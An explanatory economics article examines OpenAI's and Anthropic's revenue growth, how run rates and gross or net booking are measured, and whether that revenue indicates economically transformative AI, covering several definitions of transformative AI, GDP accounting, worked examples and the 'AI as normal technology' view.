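# AI company revenue as evidence on whether AI will transform the economy

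## How AI companies' revenue is measured and how fast it has grown

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that develop large AI models. These programs, trained on vast amounts of text and other data, can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest sales of the frontier labs ("labs" for short), the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Their combined sales grew from an annual rate of about $2 billion at the start of 2024 to about $130 billion by autumn 2026.

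Economists, investors and AI researchers disagree about what this growth implies for the wider economy. Some expect sales to level off, as they did in earlier technology industries once most potential customers were already buying. Others expect sales to keep multiplying until AI does much of the world's work, and a third group thinks future revenue depends on the tasks that AI still cannot do. They all use revenue as evidence because it shows what customers will pay for, which test scores and surveys capture poorly. The figures need some care because most are projections from a few weeks of sales, and the two labs count some of their sales differently.

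### What the labs sell

People and firms can subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude for a fixed monthly fee. Businesses can also connect their own software to a lab's models and pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A programming tool that works on a large codebase for an hour may use far more tokens than a person chatting all day, so usage fees can grow quickly without new customers.

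Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from usage fees in 2025 and $789 million from subscriptions (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*). It expects most of its revenue to keep coming from usage fees for the foreseeable future. OpenAI, by contrast, said in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions (Silicon UK, *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*). It has since pushed hard to sell coding and office tools to companies, and in 2026 it began selling advertising in ChatGPT. The advertising now brings in about $3 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

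Many customers buy AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rent out computing power from their data centers (the "cloud"). A company with an account at one of them can add Claude to the same bill. The cloud company charges the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. They are also the sales for which the labs' accounting differs most.

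### Recognized revenue and run rate

Recognized revenue is the revenue a company books for a past period under accounting rules (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP). If a company doubles in size every few months, last year's total is out of date before accountants finish calculating it. The labs therefore prefer to publicize a run rate, also called annualized revenue, which is the revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year.

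Anthropic's formula first reached the public through the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* relayed it from the news site The Information when the company's run rate was still $19 billion, and in May 2026 the Reuters columnist Karen Kwok described it in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. The company later set it out in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, on 26 October 2026. That version left third-quarter revenue blank, and Anthropic supplied the number in an amendment on 2 November, as the National Law Review recounted in *Anthropic's S-1*. A second amendment, which the regulator accepted on 10 November, added an up-to-date run rate. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, read that amendment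 and gave the calculation as follows:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13 gives a figure for 364 days, or about a year, and multiplying monthly subscriptions by 12 gives a figure for a full year. Suppose a lab collected $5 billion in usage fees over the last 28 days and $1 billion in monthly subscriptions. Its run rate would be $65 billion plus $12 billion, or $77 billion, even if it had earned only half of that over the previous twelve months. OpenAI calculates its run rate in much the same way. The Decoder says it multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, and the Wall Street Journal says it combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

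Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. Its recognized revenue for the third quarter, July to September, was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. The two annual figures differ because they describe different dates. A quarter's total reflects the average pace over three months, which for a steadily growing company is roughly the pace at the midpoint, here the middle of August. The $67.8 billion therefore falls between Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and about $71 billion on 30 September, by Ehsan's calculation. The run rate then rose by another $10 billion, or 14%, in October. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.2 billion every four weeks during the third quarter and about $6.2 billion in the four weeks to the end of October.

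The total for the twelve months to 30 September was much lower still, at about $35 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and took the figure from the prospectus. Anthropic's annual sales can therefore fairly be given as $35 billion, $68 billion or $81 billion, and a comparison with another company only makes sense if both figures are measured the same way.

Anthropic warns that its run rate is not a substitute for GAAP revenue or a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. The run rate can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including other AI developers who train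 their own models on Claude's answers. Ehsan cautions more generally that revenue tied to usage can drop as fast as it rose.

So far, the labs' run rates at the start of a year have been lower than the revenue they went on to recognize that year. Anthropic entered 2025 with a run rate of about $1 billion and recognized nearly $4.6 billion that year. It entered 2026 at about $9 billion and recognized $33.24 billion in nine months, according to *Anthropic revised S-1* in Financial Express. OpenAI started 2025 at about $5.5 billion and finished the year with $13.07 billion in revenue. A run rate turns out too low if sales keep growing after it is measured, about right if they stay flat, and too high if they fall.

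### Gross and net booking

When a customer buys an AI lab's product through a cloud company, the lab has to decide how much of the payment to count as its own revenue. Under gross booking, it records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. Under net booking, it records only the share it receives. Its profit is the same either way, but its revenue can be much higher under gross booking.

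Anthropic books revenue gross, meaning it counts everything the customer pays. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna in which a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider and Anthropic records the full $100. OpenAI books some partner sales net, counting only its share. It received 20% of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and counted only that 20% as revenue. The same $100 would therefore have added $100 to Anthropic's revenue and $20 to OpenAI's.

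Both treatments comply with GAAP. The correct treatment depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. McKenna told Axios that this depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI regarded Microsoft as the principal for Azure sales. McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

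Net booking would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%, a person familiar with its finances told Axios. The 2025 accounts are consistent with that range. Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of cloud sales, or about 16% of those sales and just under 8% of its total revenue. The 2026 accounts suggest a larger effect. In the first half of the year, fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion, an increase equal to about 17% of the period's $16.3 billion or so in total revenue. Depending on the percentage used, October's $81 billion would be between about $67 billion and $76 billion on a net basis.

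Counting sales gross, before partners take their share, would raise OpenAI's revenue. Its run rate was roughly $50 billion in autumn 2026, and onvista's *OpenAI*, a German investment commentary, estimates that it would be $61 billion to $63 billion with sales on third-party platforms included. For an earlier example of the calculation, Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* put OpenAI's share of Azure sales at about 10% of OpenAI's $25 billion run rate in February 2026, or $2.5 billion. If OpenAI received 20% of those sales, Azure customers were paying $12.5 billion for its models, and counting that amount instead of the $2.5 billion gives a run rate of $35 billion. Counting both companies' sales gross narrows Anthropic's lead in late 2026 from about $31 billion to a little under $20 billion.

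Confusion over these rules led to a widely repeated error in September 2026. In mid-August, reporters had put OpenAI's run rate at $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors it was about $50 billion. Mills then said the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's.

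Booking rules seem to account for only part of the $20 billion gap, though. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, and that they applied this rate to the $40 billion to get $68 billion. But the 70% covered growth from the end of June to the end of September, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, and the $40 billion dated from the middle of that period. The $40 billion was also calculated on a different basis. According to Dina, it included income from Microsoft's sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Asianet Newsable in *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, it was itself a grossed-up number. Working back from $50 billion, 70% growth implies a run rate of about $29 billion at the end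 of June, which is consistent with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion a year. If onvista's estimate is right, partner sales explain $11 billion to $13 billion of the gap, and applying the growth rate to the wrong starting figure explains most of the rest.

The origin of the $70 billion figure is still unclear. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

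### Revenue from 2023 to November 2026

The most reliable figures for the labs' revenue come from their audited annual accounts. Quartz (2026) reported OpenAI's for 2025, and Anthropic's are in its prospectus. The prospectus also gives quarterly figures, but companies do not normally have quarterly figures audited. Anthropic has also announced run rates when raising money or signing large deals, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, Willison (2026) and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* quote several of them.

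OpenAI has published less, and most of its run rates reached the public through unnamed sources, including those in Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, and in RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. Its second-quarter revenue is the figure it gave investors, as reported by the Wall Street Journal and in The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. The least well-supported number is the earliest one for Anthropic, about $87 million a year in January 2024, which comes from an investment firm, InterCapital. The research group Epoch AI combines company statements and press reports in a database and cautions that the press figures may be misdated or inaccurate. *An update on AI's most important number*, by its staff members You and Bye (2026), gives the combined level for the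 start of 2024.

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Figures marked "company" were stated by the lab itself, those marked "press" come from news reports or other outside sources, and those marked "derived" are calculated from the other figures.

| Date or period | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2023 | Run rate | 1 (press) | – | – | You and Bye |
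| January 2024 | Run rate | 2.0 (derived) | 0.09 (press) | 2.1 | You and Bye; InterCapital |
| End of 2024 | Run rate | 5.5 (press) | 1 (company) | 6.5 | Weber and Renbarger; Asianet Newsable |
| August 2025 | Run rate | 13 (press) | 5 (company) | 18 | You and Bye; Asianet Newsable |
| End of 2025 | Run rate | 21.4 (press) | 9 (company) | 30 | RTÉ; Willison |
| February 2026 | Run rate | 25 (press) | 14 (company) | 39 | RTÉ; Augment |
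| End of July (Anthropic), mid-August 2026 (OpenAI) | Run rate | 40 (press) | 65 (press) | 105 | Axios |
| 30 September 2026 | Run rate | almost 50 (company) | 71 (derived) | 121 | Hindustan Times; Ehsan |
| 31 October (Anthropic), 30 November 2026 (OpenAI) | Run rate | 50 (press) | 81 (company) | 131 | Hindustan Times; Ehsan |
| Year 2023 | Recognized | – | 0.04 (company) | – | Mint |
| Year 2024 | Recognized | 3.7 (press) | 0.4 (derived) | 4.1 | Silicon UK; Reuters |
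| Year 2025 | Recognized | 13.07 (audited) | 4.6 (audited) | 17.7 | Quartz; Reuters |
| Second quarter 2026 | Recognized | 6.7 (press) | 11.56 (company) | 18.3 | The Next Web; Financial Express |
| Third quarter 2026 | Recognized | – | 16.96 (company) | – | Financial Express |

The combined run rate roughly tripled in 2024, rose more than fourfold in 2025 and more than fourfold again in the first ten or eleven months of 2026. Over the whole span it grew about 60-fold, doubling about every six months. Growth sped up in early 2026, although You and Bye had expected it to slow as the labs got bigger. They call the acceleration "simply astonishing" and suggest it may have come from the models crossing a threshold in what they could do, since coding agents became much more useful around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

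The two companies in the combined line grew at very different rates. From the end of 2025 to late 2026, Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold, while OpenAI's somewhat more than doubled, with almost no growth between the end of September and the end of November. Anthropic's share of the total rose from about 15% at the end of 2024 to more than 60% two years later. Some of its gain may have come at OpenAI's expense, which is a reason to use the combined figure to measure customer demand for AI.

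Adding the two labs' revenue together mixes gross and net booking. The latest total would be about $143 billion if both labs counted partner sales in full, and roughly $117 billion to $126 billion if both excluded the partners' share. The reported $131 billion could therefore be off by around a tenth in either direction, which matters a good deal to investors but very little for explaining a 60-fold increase. The growth rate is also biased slightly upward, because Anthropic books all its sales through cloud companies gross, and these make up a much larger share of its output than in 2023. Even at 2026 fee levels, this could have added no more than about a fifth to Anthropic's revenue.

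### The size of the whole market

Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that in June 2026 the whole industry, including the two labs, was bringing in about $175 billion a year from generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code and the like). You and Bye wrote that this estimate was approaching $200 billion by late August. The figure is meant to exclude duplicate revenue. Without that step, a good deal of money would be counted twice. For example, when a software firm charges its customers for an AI writing tool and spends part of that money on tokens from OpenAI, both companies record that part as revenue.

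On these numbers, OpenAI and Anthropic took a little over half of the market in August 2026. According to You and Bye, every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese labs and France's Mistral, had revenue below $1 billion a year at last report. Most of the rest presumably went to large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft and to firms that build products on top of the labs' models. The whole market came to about 0.17% of world output, which the World Bank puts at $118 trillion for 2025.

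## What would count as economically transformative

Generative AI sales are large for such a young industry, but they equal only 0.17% of world output. Whether they are an early sign of economic transformation depends on what counts as transformative. Researchers have used the term "transformative AI" for about a decade, but with several different thresholds. Some concern how fast the economy grows, and others concern what AI can do or how much society changes, so the same outcome can meet some thresholds but not others.

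### The competing tests

The industrial-revolution test compares AI with the largest changes in history. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted a term that depended on AI's effects rather than its resemblance to a human mind. An AI that lacked many human abilities could still qualify, for instance by greatly speeding up one important field of science.

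Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers took the definition to mean something far smaller than its author intended. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars, or the "second and third industrial revolutions" (roughly, electricity and mass production, then computers).

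However, the comparison doesn't include a number. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Economists have adopted the comparison anyway. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in issuing Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which said AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and in far less time (Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed the text). Nearly 2,000 people signed it within days, including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who seldom agree on policy. The statement describes what could happen in the next ten years, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

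One measurable threshold is explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, set a slightly lower threshold for transformative AI, at 20% to 30%. A decade of 30% growth would make the world economy almost fourteen times larger, whereas a decade of 3% growth would make it about a third larger. Davidson points out that the growth rate has risen tenfold before. By one reconstruction, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. The early figures are uncertain, and no year on record comes close to 30%. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

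*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a lower threshold, based on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. The paper defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If that average is about 1% a year, a common assumption for the United States, the threshold is 3% to 5% a year.

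The paid-work test, which Karnofsky offered as part of a more detailed definition in the same essay, is based on what AI can do. AI would pass if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or that accounted for more than half of world wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people. The fixed date matters because people move on to other tasks when machines take over their work, so the tasks counted in a test based on current work would keep changing. In an early draft of their agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) observed that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did for work in 1800.

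The test is about ability, so AI could pass it years before most firms had reorganized to use it. The same is true of the description in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who asked economists at a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses that phrase for millions of AI systems that match the brightest people in nearly every kind of thinking and work 10 to 100 times faster.

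Matching electricity is a much lower bar. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries adopt and build further inventions on. It changed homes and factories almost everywhere, yet its effect is hard to see in the growth record. Davidson notes that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only real exception. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during that period. Each probably helped to keep growth going when it might otherwise have slowed, but none visibly raised the long-run rate. Even a small increase in growth matters over time, since an extra half a percentage point a year makes an economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

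### Outcomes that pass one test and fail another

These tests differ widely, as three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 show. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of office and professional work, while people keep doing construction, cleaning, farming and other physical work. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to one of the labs, published the paper. The scenarios are not predictions, and the economists attach no probabilities to them. The table applies the tests to the results, using US growth as a stand-in for world growth.

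| Test | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable to the industrial revolution | No | No | Yes, if it lasts |
| Growth of 30% a year | No (2.4%) | No (5.4%) | No (15.4%) |
| Productivity growth of at least 3% a year | No (1.2%) | No (2.3%) | Yes (7.3%) |
| AI able to do over half of paid work | No (20% of tasks) | No (30%) | Borderline (50%) |
| At least as important as electricity | Doubtful (0.4 points of extra growth) | Yes (3.4 points) | Yes (13.4 points) |

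In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, and Korinek and colleagues describe the consequences as going well beyond any event in history. But growth is only half of what Davidson's threshold requires. The comparison with the industrial revolution also depends on what happens after 2030, because a one-time gain of a third is much less than industrialization eventually delivered. Of all tasks in this scenario, AI can do 50%, firms use it for only 30%, and it does about 27% without a human worker. The scenario could arguably meet a threshold for the share of paid work AI is able to do but miss the same threshold for the share it actually does.

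Karnofsky's detailed definition includes surveillance and autonomous weapons, which could change civilization as much as industrialization did without adding to economic growth. AI could also become able to do most jobs while law, habit and a shortage of computing capacity still kept most firms from using it.

Korinek and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which AI replaces many workers but is only somewhat better than they were. It keeps the AI abilities and adoption of the substantial scenario but assumes more outright replacement, slow rehiring and little new capital. GDP ends up 7.2% above its path without AI, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Keeping the incomes of office and professional workers where they would have been would use up 84% of the GDP gain. This economy meets only the electricity growth test in the table, yet most of its workers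 would call the change enormous. "Economically transformative" therefore has to cover changes in the structure of the whole economy, such as who earns its income, as well as changes in growth.

### Why revenue is not a contribution to GDP

None of these tests is defined in terms of sales. To apply any of them to a lab's revenue, one must first relate that revenue to GDP. Commentators often do this by dividing revenue by GDP, as though revenue were a part of GDP. GDP is the sum of value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a household pays $100 for an AI writing tool. The company that makes the tool pays a lab for tokens, the lab rents computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys electricity.

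| Firm | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| Lab | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Maker of the writing tool | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Total | $210 | $110 | $100 |

The four firms report $210 in sales, but only the $100 the household spent goes into GDP. The lab contributes $20 of that, a third of its revenue. Statisticians treat chips as an investment because they last for several years. If the cloud company also buys $50 of new chips, those count toward GDP in the year they are made, which raises total sales to $260 and GDP to $150. Adding chip makers and clouds to a total for "the AI economy" therefore makes the double counting between software firms and labs much worse.

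Most of the labs' revenue comes from firms that buy AI to do their work. Such a purchase is an intermediate input, like flour for a bakery, and adds to GDP only if the firm uses it to produce something more valuable. A law firm that spends $100 on Claude and sends out the same bills as before has moved $100 of value added from itself to the AI industry. Researchers cannot easily track these purchases in official data. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that statistical agencies do not collect information on which AI services firms buy, and that existing surveys tend to lump these services together with other software.

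Some AI spending also replaces other spending. A company may buy tokens with money it used to pay a translation agency or a call center, in which case the lab gains revenue that the other business loses. That business's staff can produce something else, but the shift takes time.

All of these effects make revenue look bigger than the contribution to GDP. But revenue understates the benefit to users because it leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Someone who would have paid $200 a month for ChatGPT and pays $20 gains $180 that appears in neither OpenAI's accounts nor GDP. For free users, the whole benefit is missing. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from the first half of 2025 that put OpenAI's paying subscribers at 15.5 million, out of some 400 million weekly users. Economists have proposed ways to measure the missing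 benefit, such as experiments that ask people to choose between keeping a free service and receiving money, but GDP does not include these estimates.

Quality improvements create a similar problem. If a model gets much better and its price stays the same, users get more for their money, and real GDP (GDP adjusted for price changes) should rise. Coyle and Poquiz argue that standard price indexes may miss much of this improvement because they tend to treat a product as unchanged from one period to the next.

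### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, a lab's sales rise tenfold, from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and all its customers are firms. The lab passes $500 billion of the extra $900 billion on to cloud companies and their suppliers and keeps $400 billion as its own value added. The customers cover part of the cost by canceling $600 billion of other purchases, such as software licenses and outside consultants. They also use the AI to produce and sell an extra $300 billion of their own goods and services. Their sales and their net purchases both rise by $300 billion, so their value added stays the same. In billions of dollars, GDP changes as follows:

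400 (lab) + 500 (clouds and their suppliers) + 0 (customers) − 600 (firms that lost contracts) = 300

The lab has grown by 900%, while world GDP has grown by 0.25%. If everyone who worked on the canceled contracts found equally productive work elsewhere, the gain would eventually approach $900 billion, still under 1% of world GDP.

In the second example, the price of AI collapses. A lab initially sells 100 billion tasks a year at $1 each, for $100 billion in sales. Competition then pushes the price down to 5 cents. Firms buy a trillion tasks, ten times as many, and the lab's sales fall by half, to $50 billion. No firm would have paid $1 for any of the 900 billion additional tasks, but suppose that each lets a customer produce 50 cents of additional output on average. The customers' output rises by $450 billion and their spending on AI falls by $50 billion, so their value added rises by $500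 billion. The value added of the lab and its suppliers falls by $50 billion. GDP therefore rises by $450 billion, or about 0.4%, even though the lab's revenue halves.

This calculation holds the prices of the customers' own products fixed. If competition forces those prices down as well, GDP in dollars might hardly change, and the gain would appear only in real GDP, and only if statisticians measure the fall in prices.

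If the buyers were households using AI to plan trips or understand a diagnosis, their recorded spending would fall by $50 billion, but their consumer surplus would rise by $500 billion. Of that, $95 billion would come from paying less for the tasks they already bought and $405 billion from new tasks. So a lab's revenue can rise tenfold with little effect on GDP, or fall by half while the economy gains more than it did in the first example.

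### A ladder of revenue benchmarks

Despite those cautions, revenue is a rough guide to scale. The table compares four levels of annual sales with world GDP of $118 trillion. The last column shows how long the world economy takes to grow by the same amount at its usual rate of about 3% a year.

| Annual sales | Share of world GDP | Equivalent in ordinary world growth |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | 10 days |
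| $400 billion (a very large technology company) | 0.3% | 6 weeks |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | 3½ months |
| $10 trillion | 8.5% | Almost 3 years |

OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue in the summer of 2026. Customers find current models useful enough to spend more than $8 billion a month on them, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI is a novelty. But this revenue is almost no evidence about economic growth, because even if every dollar were new output, $100 billion would be too small to notice in world output.

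The largest technology companies each have sales in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If AI revenue reached roughly the size of one of them, say $400 billion, AI would be one of the world's biggest businesses, like smartphones or online advertising. That would not yet be a departure from the past, since today's technology giants grew to their present size without lifting growth in the richest countries above its long-run trend.

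AI revenue might reach a trillion dollars without any further technical progress. You and Bye argue that if the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion in the year to August 2027 and AI then stops improving, it will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more firms and households adopt what already exists. How quickly sales reach a trillion dollars is therefore more informative than the level itself. Reaching it in 2028 would probably mean that customers were paying for new abilities, whereas slow adoption of existing tools could explain reaching it in 2040.

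If AI revenue reached $10 trillion a year, the structure of the economy would have changed. Buyers would be spending the equivalent of a twelfth of world output on AI, and many firms and workers would have lost business to the industry or come to depend on it. Some forecasters argue that only AI with human-level abilities could earn that much.

Suppose AI sales reach $10 trillion in four years and, as in the first worked example, a third of that is new output. World economic growth would then average about 3.6% a year instead of 3%. If all of it were new output, growth would average about 4.9%. For growth to average 30% a year over the same period, the world would have to produce about $20 of additional output for every dollar of AI sales. This is possible if AI becomes very cheap relative to what it can do, but revenue would then be a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy.

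### Three hard cases

High revenue alone would not show that an AI lab is transforming the economy. Walmart sells about $700 billion of goods a year, more than five times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, but few people would claim that it is transforming economic growth. Most of that money goes to its suppliers, and if Walmart closed, its customers would buy most of their groceries elsewhere. An AI lab with the same sales would take less of its revenue from established businesses, because what it sells barely existed before 2022.

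The opposite mistake is to overlook a technology because its makers earn little from it. Coyle and Poquiz illustrate this with the steam engine. If statisticians in the early industrial revolution had recorded what industries bought from one another, their tables would have shown rising purchases of engines and rising output of cotton, but not the move from home workshops to factories, which was the real transformation. Seeing that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

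An AI system that does scientific research could be a modern equivalent. Karnofsky's detailed definition counts AI as transformative if it can independently develop another technology that causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The lab that built such a system might sell researchers only a few million dollars' worth of tokens, while most of the profits went to whoever built the resulting power plants or made the resulting drugs. A lab could also earn little from a capable model that anyone could download and run for free. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence against transformation, especially if prices are falling.

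The hardest case to classify is a $10 trillion industry that does office and professional work and leaves physical work to people. It might well pass the paid-work test. Korinek and colleagues count 62% of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, so AI could cover most US employment without doing physical work. The share is presumably lower worldwide, because more people work on farms and in factories, but Karnofsky's alternative measure, half of all wages, gives more weight to well-paid office workers in rich countries.

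The extreme scenario describes such an economy. It gives no figure for AI revenue, but capital owners' share of income rises by 15 percentage points. The same shift across the world economy would be worth about $18 trillion a year, enough to accommodate an AI industry with $10 trillion in sales. Growth reaches 15.4% a year. Wages in physical jobs end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, because work that machines cannot do becomes relatively scarce. Office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and almost 18% of them are unemployed. But in the earlier calculation, where AI mostly replaced things customers were already buying, world growth was 3.6% with the same $10 trillion in AI sales.

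## The view that AI will grow like earlier technologies

How soon AI sales could reach the trillions depends partly on how fast people and firms change the way they work. Some researchers expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity, computers and the internet did. The labs' revenue would then rise as more of the economy adopts AI, and level off once most of it has. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

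Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. The two could therefore accept that AI will one day pass the industrial-revolution test, but they doubt it will do so within a few years. Some readers still find the label misleading. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe company heads leaving most of their big decisions to AI, a bigger change than the word "normal" suggests.

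### From invention to everyday use

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI and its effect on society. It divides the chain into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples in the table are from Narayanan's slides, which have the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
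|---|---|---|
| Inventing AI methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Building products | A code editor with AI built in | Safety testing, reliability, know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn a tool and change habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Reorganizing firms, changing laws and professional rules |

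Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways their makers miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect it early. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration exist partly to catch such failures, and their checks take time.

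Developers also have to learn from real use. Better software let self-driving cars drive on harder roads, which supplied data for improving the software. Repeating this loop took more than two decades because each step had to be safe. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. Most work is more like driving than chess, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, and much of what a company knows exists only in its employees' heads. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may have to go through the loop separately.

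The later stages would take time even if the labs could improve their models arbitrarily fast. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once machines can do a task, its price tends to fall and people move on to other work. A lab that automates a job may therefore earn much less from it than employers used to pay in wages.

### What the view predicts for revenue

A lab's revenue is the number of its customers, times how much each one uses, times the price. Early adopters can push revenue up quickly for several years. Once they have fitted AI into their work, further growth has to wait for slower industries. Revenue then follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as the market fills. In the simplest kind of S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the market the sellers have already filled:

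growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − revenue ÷ ceiling)

Suppose the two labs' combined revenue would double every six months in an unlimited market. With a ceiling of $10 trillion a year, growth would have barely slowed by the time revenue reached $131 billion. With a ceiling of $400 billion, doubling would take about nine months by then. Combined revenue actually doubled about every five months in 2026. This is only weak evidence against a low ceiling, since real markets do not follow the formula exactly and growth can stop suddenly. Fast growth so far also does not show that the ceiling is very high. At one doubling every six months, revenue would go from $400 billion to $10 trillion in a little over two years, and its path would look much the same under either ceiling until it neared the lower one.

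People who expect AI to follow earlier technologies disagree about how much it will grow. The most modest forecast is that AI will become a large but ordinary industry, with sales in the hundreds of billions of dollars and little effect on economic growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu is close to this position. He estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

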